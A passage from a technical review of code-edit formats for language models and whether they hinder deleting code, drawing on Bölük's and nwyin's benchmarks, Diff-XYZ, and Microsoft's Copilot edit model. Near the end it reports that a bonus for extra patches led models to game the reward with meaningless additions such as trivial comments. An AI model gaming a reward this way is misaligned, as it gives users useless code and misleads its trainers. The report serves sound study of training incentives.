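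GPT-5 at high effort solved the most exercises even though it wrote malformed edits in 19 of the 225. Gemini wrote them in only one but finished almost five points behind. Formatting errors no longer decided the ranking among these models. Like the earlier exercises, these mostly require new code, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle deletion.

### Three edit tools on the same bugs

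In February 2026, Can Bölük, who posts as _can1357 and develops the coding agent oh-my-pi, published a more direct comparison. He gave the same 180 tasks to 16 models and changed only the edit tool. Each model attempted every task three times with each tool, in a new session each time.

To create a task, Bölük's program takes a random file from React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces, and introduces a small bug. The bug might be two swapped operators, a true changed to false, or a renamed identifier. The program then gives the model a plain-English description of the bug. One description names a function whose guard clause was removed and includes an instruction to restore the missing early return. When the agent stops, the program compares the resulting file with the original.

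Requiring the file to match the original is stricter than running tests. If a model avoids the bug by adding code around it, the result may work, but the attempt counts as a failure. A good fix that differs from the original code also fails, as Bölük acknowledges, though he considers the bugs simple enough that most fixes just reverse the change that introduced them.

The first of his three tools, which he calls "patch", uses the diff-like format that OpenAI developed for its Codex coding agent. The second, "replace", works like Anthropic's `str_replace`. The third is his own format, hashline, which tags every line with a short checksum, much as antirez's tool does. The discount function would look something like this, with made-up tags:

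```
1:a3|def total(cart):
2:f1|    amount = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
3:0e|    amount = amount * 0.9
4:7c|    return round(amount, 2)
```

The model can replace a line or a range of lines, or insert text after a line. For a longer edit, it has to list every line in antirez's tool but only the first and last in hashline, so deleting thirty lines in hashline takes no more text than deleting two.

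The tags have only two or three characters, so they don't catch every outdated edit. Two hexadecimal digits, as in Bölük's examples, allow 256 possible tags, so a changed line would keep its old tag by chance about once in 256 times.

Bölük found that patch was the worst format for nearly every model and that hashline matched or beat replace for most of them. The weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7 per cent of tasks with patch and 68.3 per cent with hashline, or 12 and 123 tasks per run. According to oh-my-pi's project page, a MiniMax model's score rose by a factor of 2.1. Gemini 3 Flash solved 78.3 per cent with hashline, 5 percentage points more than with replace.

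Bölük also reports that the patch format failed 50.7 per cent of the time for Grok 4 and 46.2 per cent for GLM-4.7. These failure rates are not directly comparable with the scores, which give the share of tasks solved.

Grok 4 Fast produced 61 per cent fewer output tokens with hashline. Bölük attributes this to the end of "retry loops", in which the model's edit fails and it tries again. The suspicion about deletion assumes that a model may switch to a different change when its edit fails. If Bölük is right, Grok 4 Fast mostly responded to failed edits by trying again, but he doesn't report whether the later attempts made the same change as the first.

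### Doubts about the comparison

For most models, the gains over patch are probably large because the models are unfamiliar with that format. Bölük says that models other than OpenAI's don't know patch's rules. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* adds that OpenAI's Codex agent restricts the model's output to text that fits the format's grammar, and that a fair test of patch should do the same.

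The difference between hashline and replace is smaller and less certain. One commenter on Hacker News says that hashline did worse than replace for 8 of the 16 models, while another says that only the two Codex models did worse with hashline. They may be referring to different comparisons, since hashline beat patch for 14 of the 16 models, according to a package page on the website of Pi, the open-source agent from which Bölük developed oh-my-pi. Bölük's post gives the headline figures, but its text has no table that would settle the count against replace.

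Another commenter on Hacker News points out that Bölük did not test plain line numbers without checksums. His results therefore cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the checksum and how much from not having to quote the old code.

The agent also had a tool for writing files, whichever edit tool Bölük gave it. In oh-my-pi that tool can overwrite an existing file, so a model whose edits failed could have rewritten the whole file instead. The benchmark therefore does not strictly compare three formats used alone, although Grok Code Fast 1's score of 6.7 per cent with the patch format suggests that it rarely rewrote files successfully.

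Bölük supports his argument with aider's results, but he gets some details wrong. He writes that the choice of format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26 to 59 per cent, but those are the scores of the older June GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 20 to 61 per cent. He also says that GPT-3.5 scored only 19 per cent with the same format. That figure appears to come from the earlier Exercism exercises, where GPT-3.5 used search-and-replace blocks. Neither mistake affects his own measurements.

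### A replication with a different result

In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin checked Bölük's result before choosing a default format for an agent called tau. The replication also introduces small bugs into existing code, but it has 20 tasks each in Python, TypeScript and Rust. Three models attempted each task once. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with replace, followed by the percentage solved with hashline.

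| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 / 70 | 80 / 85 | 95 / 90 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65 / 50 | 75 / 70 | 45 / 55 |

Across all models and languages, 143 of 180 attempts succeeded with replace and 136 of 180 with hashline. Replace led only in Python, where it had 50 successes out of 60 to hashline's 41. The two formats tied at 48 in TypeScript, and hashline led 47 to 45 in Rust. nwyin suggests that line-anchored edits may go wrong more often in Python because indentation affects what the code does.

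With 20 tasks per language, one task changes a score by five percentage points, and nwyin warns that the results are not statistically rigorous. The hashline results also come from earlier runs, before nwyin added a feature to tau that accepts quotations with small whitespace differences. The feature should not have favoured replace, because it was never used in a trace of 134 replace edits.

The two benchmarks differ in other ways that might explain the disagreement. According to nwyin, Bölük's agent could use a language server, a program that checks code for errors as it changes, which gave it feedback that tau did not provide. Bölük's post doesn't mention a language server. Gemini 3 Flash, which both benchmarks tested, gained five points with hashline on Bölük's React files and five on nwyin's TypeScript, but lost 25 on Python. The gain may therefore be real for JavaScript and similar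 languages but not hold for others.

nwyin's trace also shows what goes wrong when a model has to quote existing code. Of the 134 edits, 20 failed. In about eight, the model had copied the line numbers from the display into its quotation. In about eleven, it had quoted text that didn't exist in the file at all. Only one had a small whitespace error.

In these runs, the models either copied the text exactly or got it badly wrong. If this pattern is typical, the risk of failure may depend less on the length of a deletion than the earlier calculation assumed. But fixing small bugs requires only short quotations, so the trace doesn't show what would happen if a model had to quote thirty lines.

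nwyin concludes that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of format. With replace, Gemini 3 Flash solved 90 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4.1 mini about 62 per cent, a far wider gap than the four points between the two formats overall.

### Bugs that need no deletion

Both benchmarks reverse a known change, so the type of bug determines whether the correct fix adds, replaces or removes code. The table sorts the two developers' examples.

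| Bug introduced | Benchmark | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| Guard clause removed | Bölük | Adds lines |
| Statement deleted | nwyin | Adds a line or more |
| Optional chaining removed | Bölük | Adds characters within a line |
| Operators swapped | Bölük | Replaces code within a line |
| Number off by one | Bölük | Replaces code within a line |
| Identifier renamed | Bölük | Replaces code within a line |
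| Boolean flipped | Both | Replaces code within a line |
| Arguments swapped | nwyin | Replaces code within a line |

Optional chaining is a JavaScript notation, `?.`, that lets code continue safely when a value is missing. Neither post mentions a bug that a model would fix by deleting code, but both developers present their lists as examples, so the benchmarks may include other types of bug. In the one task that Bölük shows in full, the correct answer is to add a guard.

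Neither developer gives results by type of bug. Such results would be useful even without deletions, because the formulas predict that hashline should help more with a missing guard clause, where replace has to quote an anchor twice, than with a flipped boolean. A later version of the benchmark, in a copy of oh-my-pi's code, has eight tasks for each type of bug, drawn from TypeScript's source code, which would make this comparison easy.

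### Which of the three claims they can test

These benchmarks are mainly relevant to the first claim, that some formats make deleting code harder or riskier than adding it. They show that the format can have a large effect on whether an edit succeeds, at least for weaker models or unfamiliar notations. They don't report deletions and additions separately, so they can't show which of the two a format hinders more. Aider's refactoring benchmark comes closest to measuring this, since its scoring program already checks whether the class has shrunk. Its developer would only need to report how many answers failed that check in each format.

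Testing the second claim, that models add code because deleting is harder, requires tasks in which a model could do either. The Exercism exercises and the listed bugs give it little or nothing to delete. The refactoring tasks explicitly ask for a move, so a model that leaves the old method in place has disobeyed the prompt, which is different from choosing to build around old code without being told what to remove. The benchmarks also cannot test the third claim, that patches grow more accretive as a result, because they don't measure how much unnecessary code the patches leave behind.

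A small change to Bölük's generator would make his benchmark much more informative. The generator could insert an unwanted statement, such as the stale discount, and describe only the symptom, that customers pay too little. A model would pass if it deleted the line, which would restore the original file, but fail if it put a guard above the line, even if the price came out right. Running the same tasks with all three tools would show whether models add more guards when deletion is harder to write, and keeping the rejected edits would show whether they try to delete the line first.

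## Academic experiments that vary the format

The tool makers scored each edit as a whole, so their results don't distinguish a failed deletion from a failed insertion. In at least one academic experiment, researchers scored the two separately. In others, they trained the same model on several formats, which reduces the advantage of a notation the model was already trained on.

### Scoring added and deleted lines separately

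*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurately models write a change when they are given the intended result. The benchmark has 1,000 changes that developers made to open-source projects, 200 each in Python, JavaScript, Java, Kotlin and Rust. In the main task, the model is given the old code and the new code and writes the difference between them in a given format. Any mistake is a mistake in writing the edit, because the model doesn't have to find a bug or decide what to remove.

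A program compares the lines that the model marked as added with the lines that the developer added, and does the same for deleted lines. Each comparison gives an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the marked lines that are right, with recall R, the share of the right lines that the model marked:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the developer deleted ten lines and the model marks eight of them plus two others, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, for added lines first and then for deleted lines. The prompt described each format and included one example.

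| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97 / 97 | 80 / 79 | 97 / 93 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 97 / 95 | 97 / 95 | 95 / 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 / 94 | 95 / 94 | 94 / 87 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90 / 88 | 84 / 85 | 95 / 93 |
| GPT-4o | 90 / 84 | 80 / 72 | 91 / 83 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82 / 78 | 79 / 75 | 8 / 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 74 / 64 | 50 / 44 | 91 / 82 |
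| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42 / 34 | 32 / 26 | 61 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 18 / 21 | 24 / 21 | 27 / 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 8 / 9 | 9 / 11 | 36 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 4 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

Deleted lines usually score lower than added lines, except among the smallest models. For the five models at the top of the table, the gap averages two points with standard unified diffs and five with search-and-replace blocks. Taken at face value, this supports the claim that some formats make deleting riskier than adding.

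With search-and-replace, however, part of the gap seems to come from the scoring. Claude 4 Sonnet's blocks produced the right file, ignoring differences in blank lines, in 94 per cent of tasks, but its average score for deleted lines was only 90. An edit that produces the right file must have deleted the right lines, so the average should be at least 94 unless some correct edits lost marks.

The likely reason is that the format quotes unchanged lines as an anchor to mark where an edit goes. Suppose an edit adds ten lines, deletes two, and quotes two unchanged lines. Those two lines appear in both halves of the block. A program that counts the whole upper half as deleted and the whole lower half as added would find twelve additions, ten of them right, and four deletions, two of them right. The edit would score 91 for added lines and 67 for deleted lines, although it is perfect. Glukhov and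 colleagues don't explain how they turn a block into added and deleted lines, so we can't tell how much of the five-point gap comes from this.

Unified diffs are less prone to the problem, since only a line with a minus sign counts as deleted. With them, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delete as accurately as they add, while Claude 4 Sonnet is two points less accurate at deleting, GPT-4o six, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ten. Deletions appear to be harder to write than additions for mid-range models, but the best models of 2025 handled both almost equally well.

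Even for the weaker models, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that they left old code in place, because F1 also falls when a model deletes lines that should have stayed. A single wrong line also lowers the score more when few lines are right. Only 2.2 per cent of the edits purely delete code, while 16.3 per cent purely add it, so a typical edit may well delete fewer lines than it adds.

In one format, Glukhov and colleagues replaced the plus, minus and space with the words ADD, DEL and CON. This tested whether the minus sign itself is a problem, since a model that writes a space in its place leaves a stale line in the file. Most models did far worse with the words. GPT-4o scored 2 for both added and deleted lines, and even Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 83 for added lines and 82 for deleted lines. Since both scores fell together, the models were probably struggling with the unfamiliar notation,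 so the result is only weak evidence about the minus sign.

### Whether the edit produces the right file

A format can have a gap between adding and deleting and still be the best choice for a deletion, if more of its edits work. Search-and-replace blocks produced the right file more often than unified diffs for all the larger models:

| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
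| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% |

GPT-4o marked most of the right lines in its unified diffs, with scores of 90 and 84, but fewer than half of the diffs produced the correct file. Applying a diff is all or nothing, so one misquoted context line can make an edit fail even when its additions and deletions are correct. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search-and-replace does better because the model doesn't have to predict line numbers or hunk lengths.

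Leaving the line numbers out of the unified diff, as aider does, made no clear difference for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it lowered GPT-4.1's success rate from 81 to 69 per cent. The program that applied the diffs ignored the numbers whenever it could place a hunk without them, so the numbers must have helped the model write the diff. Glukhov and colleagues think that line numbers encourage models to write hunks in the order they appear in the file, and that diffs without numbers are rarer in training data.

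In the other two tasks, the model writes a whole file. In one, it receives the old code and a unified diff and writes the new code. In the reverse task, it receives the new code and the diff and writes the old code. Reversing a diff turns additions into deletions, so 16.3 per cent of the reverse tasks require only removal. If models found it hard to leave code out when copying a file, they should do worse on the reverse task.

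With a generic prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 95 per cent correct to 87 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 91 to 77, but GPT-4.1 rose from 92 to 93 and GPT-4o from 83 to 88. These results show no general penalty for leaving code out. The reverse task also requires the model to restore lines that the developer deleted, and the scores don't separate the two kinds of mistake.

All these results come from models that answered without a reasoning stage. They show how well a model can write out a given deletion, but not whether it would choose to make that deletion.

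### How quoted context uses up the savings

In an ordinary task, the model has to work out the change as well as write it. *Cascaded Code Editing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats on aider's 225 programming exercises, with two attempts at each. It tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Format | V3 solved | V3 tokens | R1 solved | R1 tokens |
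|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file rewrite | 56.0% | 357,100 | 67.6% | 2.6 million |
| Search-and-replace | 55.6% | 352,500 | 65.8% | 2.5 million |
| Unified diff | 52.4% | 381,200 | 64.0% | 2.8 million |

DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 7 per cent more tokens with unified diffs than when it rewrote the whole file, and only about 1 per cent fewer with search-and-replace. Wang and colleagues call this the "Context Tax". They say models quote a lot of surrounding code to make sure the edit is applied in the right place, and these extra tokens offset what the models save by not copying the rest of the file.

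This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't count the quoted context separately. The exercises may also explain much of the result, because they start from short files that the model has to fill in, which leaves little unchanged code to skip. Failed first attempts also add tokens, though not many. DeepSeek-V3 needed about five more second attempts with unified diffs than with whole files, out of nearly 390 attempts in all.

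If models do quote more lines than they need, the suspicion about deletion is weaker, because a search-and-replace insertion includes the quoted lines in both the search text and the replacement. Inserting a three-line guard with ten quoted lines therefore takes 23 lines, while deleting a stale twenty-line passage takes 20 if the model quotes only that passage.

Wang and colleagues also used a separate set of file edits to measure how far search-and-replace output strayed from the reference. Of the lines the model changed, 40.1 per cent differed from the reference, while 10.5 per cent of the required changes were missing. So the model made unneeded changes at a higher rate than it left out necessary ones. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the extra changes may be harmless, such as new or reworded comments. The two rates don't distinguish added lines from deleted ones, and a model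 that built new code around old code could do badly on both.

In the researchers' own method, a large model writes a sketch containing only the changed code, and a small model merges the sketch into the file. With DeepSeek-V3, this reduced the large model's output to about 221,500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 with a specially trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 75.1 per cent of the exercises, compared with 67.6 per cent when R1 rewrote the files itself.

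A sketch makes deletion ambiguous, because a line missing from it may be unchanged or deleted, and the small model has to work out which. In one of the paper's examples, the sketch correctly redefines two methods, `tree_map` and `tree_filter`, but an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model drops or garbles two neighbouring functions that it should have kept. Training removed most of these errors. The trained models missed 2.1 per cent of the changes in the sketch, and 5.2 per cent of their edits went beyond it. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the missed changes were deletions.

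### Training one model in every format

Prompted models have seen some formats far more often than others, so comparisons between formats are hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by fine-tuning the same models on the same edits, converted into a different format each time. In *CursorCore*, Jiang and colleagues had earlier compared formats for trained models, but Cheng and colleagues varied more of the formats' details one at a time.

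The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each figure is the average of five scores on Python editing and bug fixing. Four scores measure the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and the fifth also counts tasks solved on a second attempt, after the model is shown which tests failed.

| What the model writes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Unified diff located by line number | 33.15% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source code | 37.66% |
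| Diff located by quoted content, old and new lines interleaved | 45.13% |
| Diff located by quoted content, old block followed by new block | 54.43% |
| Rewritten blocks, such as loops and branches | 55.98% |
| Rewritten functions | 57.32% |
| Whole code | 57.07% |

Cheng and colleagues also tried diff formats on two other models. These formats ranked in the same order, but the rank of whole code varied. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 41.95 per cent of tasks with numbered diffs, 62.16 per cent with content-located diffs, 64.89 per cent with rewritten functions and 63.89 per cent with whole code. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did best with whole code, solving 52.21 per cent, compared with 50.79 per cent with rewritten functions.

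Wrong line numbers did the most harm, because the program that applied the diffs followed them without checking and damaged the code. Showing line numbers next to the source code improved results by less than five points. Diffs without context lines did even worse, at 14.07 per cent. A program like GNU's patch, which uses the context to correct wrong line numbers, might have applied some of the edits correctly, so the 33.15 per cent result depends on the program as well as the notation.

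Edits located by quoted content were much less likely to land in the wrong place and damage the file. However, the models often quoted too little, so the program rejected the edit and left the file unchanged. When the training examples used the shortest possible quotations, the models solved 45.68 per cent of tasks, nearly nine percentage points less than when the examples had at least three lines of context.

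A rejected deletion leaves the stale code in place. For four of the five scores, the model had only one attempt, so it could not correct the quotation as a coding agent can after seeing an error message. Those four scores probably overstate how much harm a rejected edit does in an agent.

### Keeping old and new code apart

The rise from 45.13 to 54.43 per cent comes only from rearranging the lines inside each hunk. The lower-scoring format interleaves unchanged lines with the lines marked for removal and addition, as an ordinary unified diff does. In the higher-scoring format, the model writes the complete old passage and then the complete new one. Cheng and colleagues think unchanged lines in the middle of a hunk disorient the model. Search-and-replace blocks, which also keep old and new code separate, scored about the same, at 55.90 per cent.

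This supports the advice in aider's prompt to delete a whole block and write it again. It also suggests that token count is a poor guide to difficulty, because a separated hunk is longer, since it repeats the unchanged lines, but the model gets it right more often.

The last improvement came from quoting complete pieces of code. To build the training examples, Cheng and colleagues used a parser to divide each file into nested blocks. If an edit only inserted code, they took the smallest block containing the insertion point. If it deleted lines, they took the smallest run of neighbouring blocks containing all the deleted lines. Then they widened the quotation until it occurred only once in the file. In the function-level version, they ignored loops and branches, so a change anywhere inside a function became a rewrite of that function.

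Cheng and colleagues argue that this suits language models because they were originally trained mostly on well-formed code, and a fragment that starts halfway through a loop is unnatural to write. The program that applies the edits doesn't need a parser, since it only has to find the old text and replace it with the new text.

Function-level rewriting also changes how many tokens a deletion takes compared with an addition. If the thirty stale lines from the earlier example belong to a fifty-line function, the model deletes them by quoting all fifty lines and writing back the remaining twenty. To add a three-line guard, it quotes the same fifty lines and writes 53. At ten tokens a line, the deletion takes 700 tokens and the guard 1,030, whereas the guard was by far the shorter edit with an ordinary search-and-replace block.

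With function-level edits, the most accurate diff format in this study, deleting code takes few tokens relative to adding it. On CanItEdit tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, these edits averaged 547 tokens, compared with 613 for content-located diffs and 648 for the whole code. If models respond to length, switching from line-level to function-level edits should lead them to delete more. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much their models deleted, but they have trained models in both formats, which is most of what such a test would need.

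### Changes in several places

Removing a feature often takes several changes, while adding a guard takes one. Anything that makes scattered edits difficult could therefore discourage deletion, even if each edit is easy to write.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this difficulty in masked diffusion models in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the code on both sides. This seems ideal for editing because a program could keep the existing code fixed and put blanks only where something should change, but the model must first decide where the blanks belong.

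Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model called DiffuCoder on 20,602 Python edits and tested it on the 210 tasks of CanItEdit. Of these, 68 require a change in one place and 142 in several.

| Format | Solved, one place | Solved, several places |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace | 48.5% | 11.3% |
| Line commands, then filling in blanks | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| Whole-file rewrite | 27.9% | 3.5% |
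| Unified diff | 13.2% | 0.0% |

In the format with line commands, the model first writes instructions such as "delete lines a-b" or "insert new lines after line c", and a program uses them to prepare the blanks. A deletion needs no new code. The format still did worse than search-and-replace, mainly because the model named the wrong lines.

The table doesn't establish a ranking of formats, because Tao and colleagues didn't use the same learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data or output randomness throughout. Such details can change the results a great deal. With search-and-replace, the share of all tasks solved ranged from 4.3 to 23.3 per cent, depending on how the researchers controlled the length of the output.

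Ordinary models also don't score as low. On the half of the tasks with detailed instructions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 43.7 per cent of the multi-place edits by rewriting the whole file, and GPT-4o solved 69.0 per cent. GPT-4o did only about ten points better on single-place edits. So most of the diffusion model's trouble with multi-place edits must come from the model itself.

### Missing a place and marking too much

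The more useful part of the study separates finding where to edit from writing the code. Tao and colleagues gave the model the correct regions for each edit and let it read the old code, so it only had to write the new code. It solved 25.4 per cent of the tasks that required edits in several places. They then damaged the regions in controlled ways and kept everything else the same.

| Regions supplied | Multi-place tasks solved |
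|---|---|
| All correct | 25.4% |
| One unnecessary region added | 20.4% |
| Two unnecessary regions added | 8.5% |
| Every region one line wider on each side | 7.7% |
| One required region missing | 6.3% |

If a region is missing, the model can't change the code there, because the program keeps all code outside the regions fixed. The model often missed regions when it had to find them itself. In search-and-replace format, its quotations touched every required region in only 31 of the 142 tasks, and in 45 tasks it proposed just one edit.

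Old code can also survive because the model fails to find it, even when deletions are short to write and no edits are rejected. For example, a model may remove a function but miss a setting that only the function used. To distinguish this from deletion avoidance, an experimenter could give the model the location of all the stale code and check whether it still leaves some behind.

Differences in training may explain why wider regions hurt performance here, while quoting more code helped in function-level rewriting. Cheng and colleagues trained their models to rewrite whole functions, whereas Tao and colleagues trained theirs on tightly drawn regions and widened the regions only for the test. The diffusion model was also bad at long passages. Among tasks with a single region, it solved more than half of those that needed up to 32 tokens of new code and none of those that needed 65 or more.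 Adding a line on each side may have hurt mainly by making the passages longer.

### Edits that mostly add

The training data and the tests in these studies involve far more adding than deleting. In the 20,602 edits that Tao and colleagues used for training, the average edit inserts 36 tokens and deletes 7, not counting substituted tokens. About 24 per cent of the edits only insert, and about 5 per cent only delete. A model fine-tuned on such data gets much more practice at adding than at deleting, whatever format it learns to write.

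The imbalance is even greater in CanItEdit, which Cheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also used. The correct answer is at least six lines longer than the original code in 100 of its 210 tasks, and at least six lines shorter in only two. Those two must be a single problem, because each problem appears with two versions of its instructions. A model that could not delete a long passage in any format would therefore lose very few points.

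In *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) used a program to break finished code into a series of insertions, and trained models to write code one insertion at a time. The training data therefore contains examples of adding to existing code but none of deleting it.

A model trained on insertions may still delete code when a task requires it. The insertions build a new program from nothing, so there is no stale code to remove, and the model may have learned about deletion earlier from other data. To measure the effect of training on insertions, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on insertions and another on both insertions and deletions, in the same format, and compare what the two delete. If the first copy left more old code behind, the difference would be due to the training examples, since the format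 would be the same.

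## Format choices in deployed editors and what they report

Developers of a deployed editor can measure what people do with a model's suggestions, which benchmarks leave out. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how Microsoft moved Copilot's suggestions to a line-anchored format and reports live tests on users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Other toolmakers publish fewer results, but their documentation shows which operations a model can use, and the tools differ most in how a model deletes code.

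### From three models to one

Copilot used to rely on three models to produce the suggestions it shows while a developer types. One continued the text at the cursor. Another suggested nearby edits by rewriting a window from two lines above the cursor to five lines below it. The third predicted where a more distant edit should go, and the nearby-edit model then ran again at that line. A single suggestion could require four model calls in a row.

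The new model writes a list of patches in the notation described earlier, in which every patch deletes at least one line. It outputs nothing when it has no edit to suggest. Microsoft's teams also considered tool calls, which are more common in pretraining data, but found the patches more compact.

The switch to patches changed how many tokens a deletion takes. The old format worked like a whole-file rewrite of an eight-line window, so leaving lines out made the output shorter. At ten tokens a line, deleting five of the eight lines took 30 tokens in the window and takes 60 as a patch. Adding a three-line guard took 110 tokens in the window and takes 60 as a patch. Deletion was therefore always the shorter edit in the old format, but in the new one, deleting five lines takes as many tokens as adding the guard. However, the new model can remove a function and the calls to it, even in other files,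 in a single response, whereas the old one could not delete anything outside its eight lines.

Microsoft's teams report that when they converted existing training examples to the patch format, the same examples sometimes led to different behaviour, including more incremental edits. They give no figures, and they changed the prompt along with the output format. Incremental edits also don't necessarily leave old code behind. Still, the observation bears directly on whether formats change what models do, because it concerns the content of the edits, which most comparisons of formats don't examine.

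### What the live tests measured

Microsoft's teams ran live tests on 14 versions of a model that handled both nearby and distant edits. To test the final version, they randomly assigned users to the old system or the new one. Both groups kept the separate completion model. The table shows how the new system compared with the old, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
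| Output tokens per response | −58.93% ± 1.54 |
| Time to display a suggestion | −6.77% ± 1.98 |
| Suggestions accepted per user | −2.63% ± 9.35 |
| Suggestions dismissed per user | +16.00% ± 19.10 |

The fall in tokens is about what the change of format alone should produce. Replacing one line takes 80 tokens in an eight-line window and 30 as a patch, a reduction of 62 per cent. But the test compared whole systems, and the new one also had different training data, a shorter prompt and a cache that let the editor show the second edit in a response without calling the model again. Microsoft's teams don't report an experiment that changes only the format.

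Time to display fell much less than output length. One likely reason is that the completion model, which the token count leaves out, still supplied many of the suggestions in both groups.

Next, Microsoft's teams switched off the completion model and used the new model for completions instead. The patch format could already express a completion as an insertion at the cursor, yet users accepted 22.45 per cent fewer suggestions. After the teams trained the model further on completions and changed the editor, acceptance no longer differed significantly from the two-model version. Deletion could present the same problem, because adding a delete command to a tool doesn't ensure that a model will use it well.

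### Duplicated lines and misplaced insertions

Microsoft's teams wrote seventeen rules for a valid patch. Breaking any of thirteen of them is a critical error, because the patch either cannot be applied correctly or leaves a visible defect. Two of the thirteen cover added lines that repeat the code just before or just after the edit. In `pricing.py`, this patch would break the second of those rules:

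```
pricing.py:3
-    amount = amount * 0.9
+    amount = amount * 0.8
+    return round(amount, 2)
```

Line 4 already returns the rounded amount, so the function now ends with two identical returns. The patch either added a line it didn't need or failed to delete the old one. Some duplicated code therefore comes from a missing deletion, even when the edit was only supposed to replace a line.

The report gives no separate rate for duplication. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, eleven versions of the model broke at least one of the rules in between 2.36 and 12.23 per cent of their responses with edits. After reinforcement learning, the median for a group of nine candidates was 0.56 per cent.

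These low rates were not conclusive. Two earlier candidates passed the benchmarks and their live tests, but the team found duplicated code, misplaced insertions and too-frequent suggestions in further testing. Microsoft's teams then put together 19 test cases for recurring failures and used them to screen later versions.

The misplaced insertions show what the required deletion can and cannot do. Suppose a form has the fields `name`, `email` and `phone`, and the developer wants `password` after `email`. The model can anchor the insertion correctly and still write:

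```
form.py:2
-email
+password
+email
```

The line number is right and the quoted line matches, but the patch inserts the new field above `email` instead of below it. Swapping the last two lines of the patch would fix it. The anchor protects against a wrong line number but doesn't prevent an insertion on the wrong side of the right line. The model also tended to repeat this mistake throughout a response.

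Microsoft's teams had another language model rewrite 355 of these bad responses. Training the model to imitate the corrected versions made no noticeable difference. The teams then used each example five times in reinforcement learning and added a second grader, which set the reward to zero if it found a misplaced insertion. The share of responses that passed this check rose from 73.2 to 76.9 per cent, measured on training data that included many difficult cases. The final model of this phase passed all 19 test cases. The results don't separate the effect of the grader from that of the repeated examples.

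To reduce duplication and other invalid patches, the teams repaired 560 examples, used them in both kinds of training, and gave no reward for critical errors. Duplication returned when they added more completion examples, and the model began to repeat either the line before an insertion or a larger block. A new rule against this improved results on the relevant test cases, but one duplication case still failed in every version of the combined model they evaluated. They judged that the remaining failure had a limited effect on users and released the model.

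### Other pressures to add code

A completion, which only adds text, is the right kind of edit in more than 70 per cent of the cases where Copilot can suggest one. In the last stage of training, Microsoft's teams raised the share of edits displayed as insertions within or after existing text from 32 to 66 per cent. They also trained the model to write longer completions, using a grader that rejects, for example, a function signature that lacks the body given in the reference answer. The average number of characters inserted per patch rose from 38 to 59.

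The measures of success may also favour adding code. One counts the characters that a user accepts and has not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes, and a suggestion to delete thirty lines contains no new characters. In 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* listed a 20 per cent gain in accepted and retained characters first among the improvements in an earlier model. Microsoft's teams don't explain how they count deletions, but they also track accepted suggestions, where a deletion can count as much as an insertion.

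The system's speed also depends on the type of edit. Copilot's editor predicts how the response will begin, and the model checks the prediction in one pass instead of writing that text token by token. The prediction assumes an insertion at the cursor. It contains the path, the line number, the current line marked for deletion and the same line written back, so the model has to generate only the new code. In a load test with 16 simultaneous clients, responses took 577 milliseconds on average with this prediction and 693 with one that contained only the path. The prediction thus removes much of the delay that deleting and rewriting the current line would otherwise add to an insertion. If the right edit is a pure deletion, the model rejects the last part of the prediction, so the prediction affects speed but not the choice of edit.

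A reward can also directly lead models to write unnecessary code. To encourage responses with several edits, the teams tried a bonus for additional patches. The median number of patches per response rose only from 1.33 to 1.41, and the models learned to earn the bonus with meaningless additions such as trivial comments. A language model acting as judge approved 30.7 per cent of suggestions from the candidates trained with the bonus and 34.4 per cent from those trained without it. The teams removed the bonus, although the two groups also differed in other ways. All the candidates used the same format, so the format alone can't explain the meaningless additions.

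One of 25 survey respondents complained that Copilot restored text after they had deleted it. The prompt already includes an instruction not to revert the developer's last change unless it contains an obvious error.

Microsoft's teams have more data on deletions than the report includes. One of their benchmarks records the average size of both insertions and deletions, but the report gives only the insertion sizes. The editor also has a separate display for deletions, but the report groups them with other edits when it compares how often users dismiss suggestions.

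### Tools with and without a delete command

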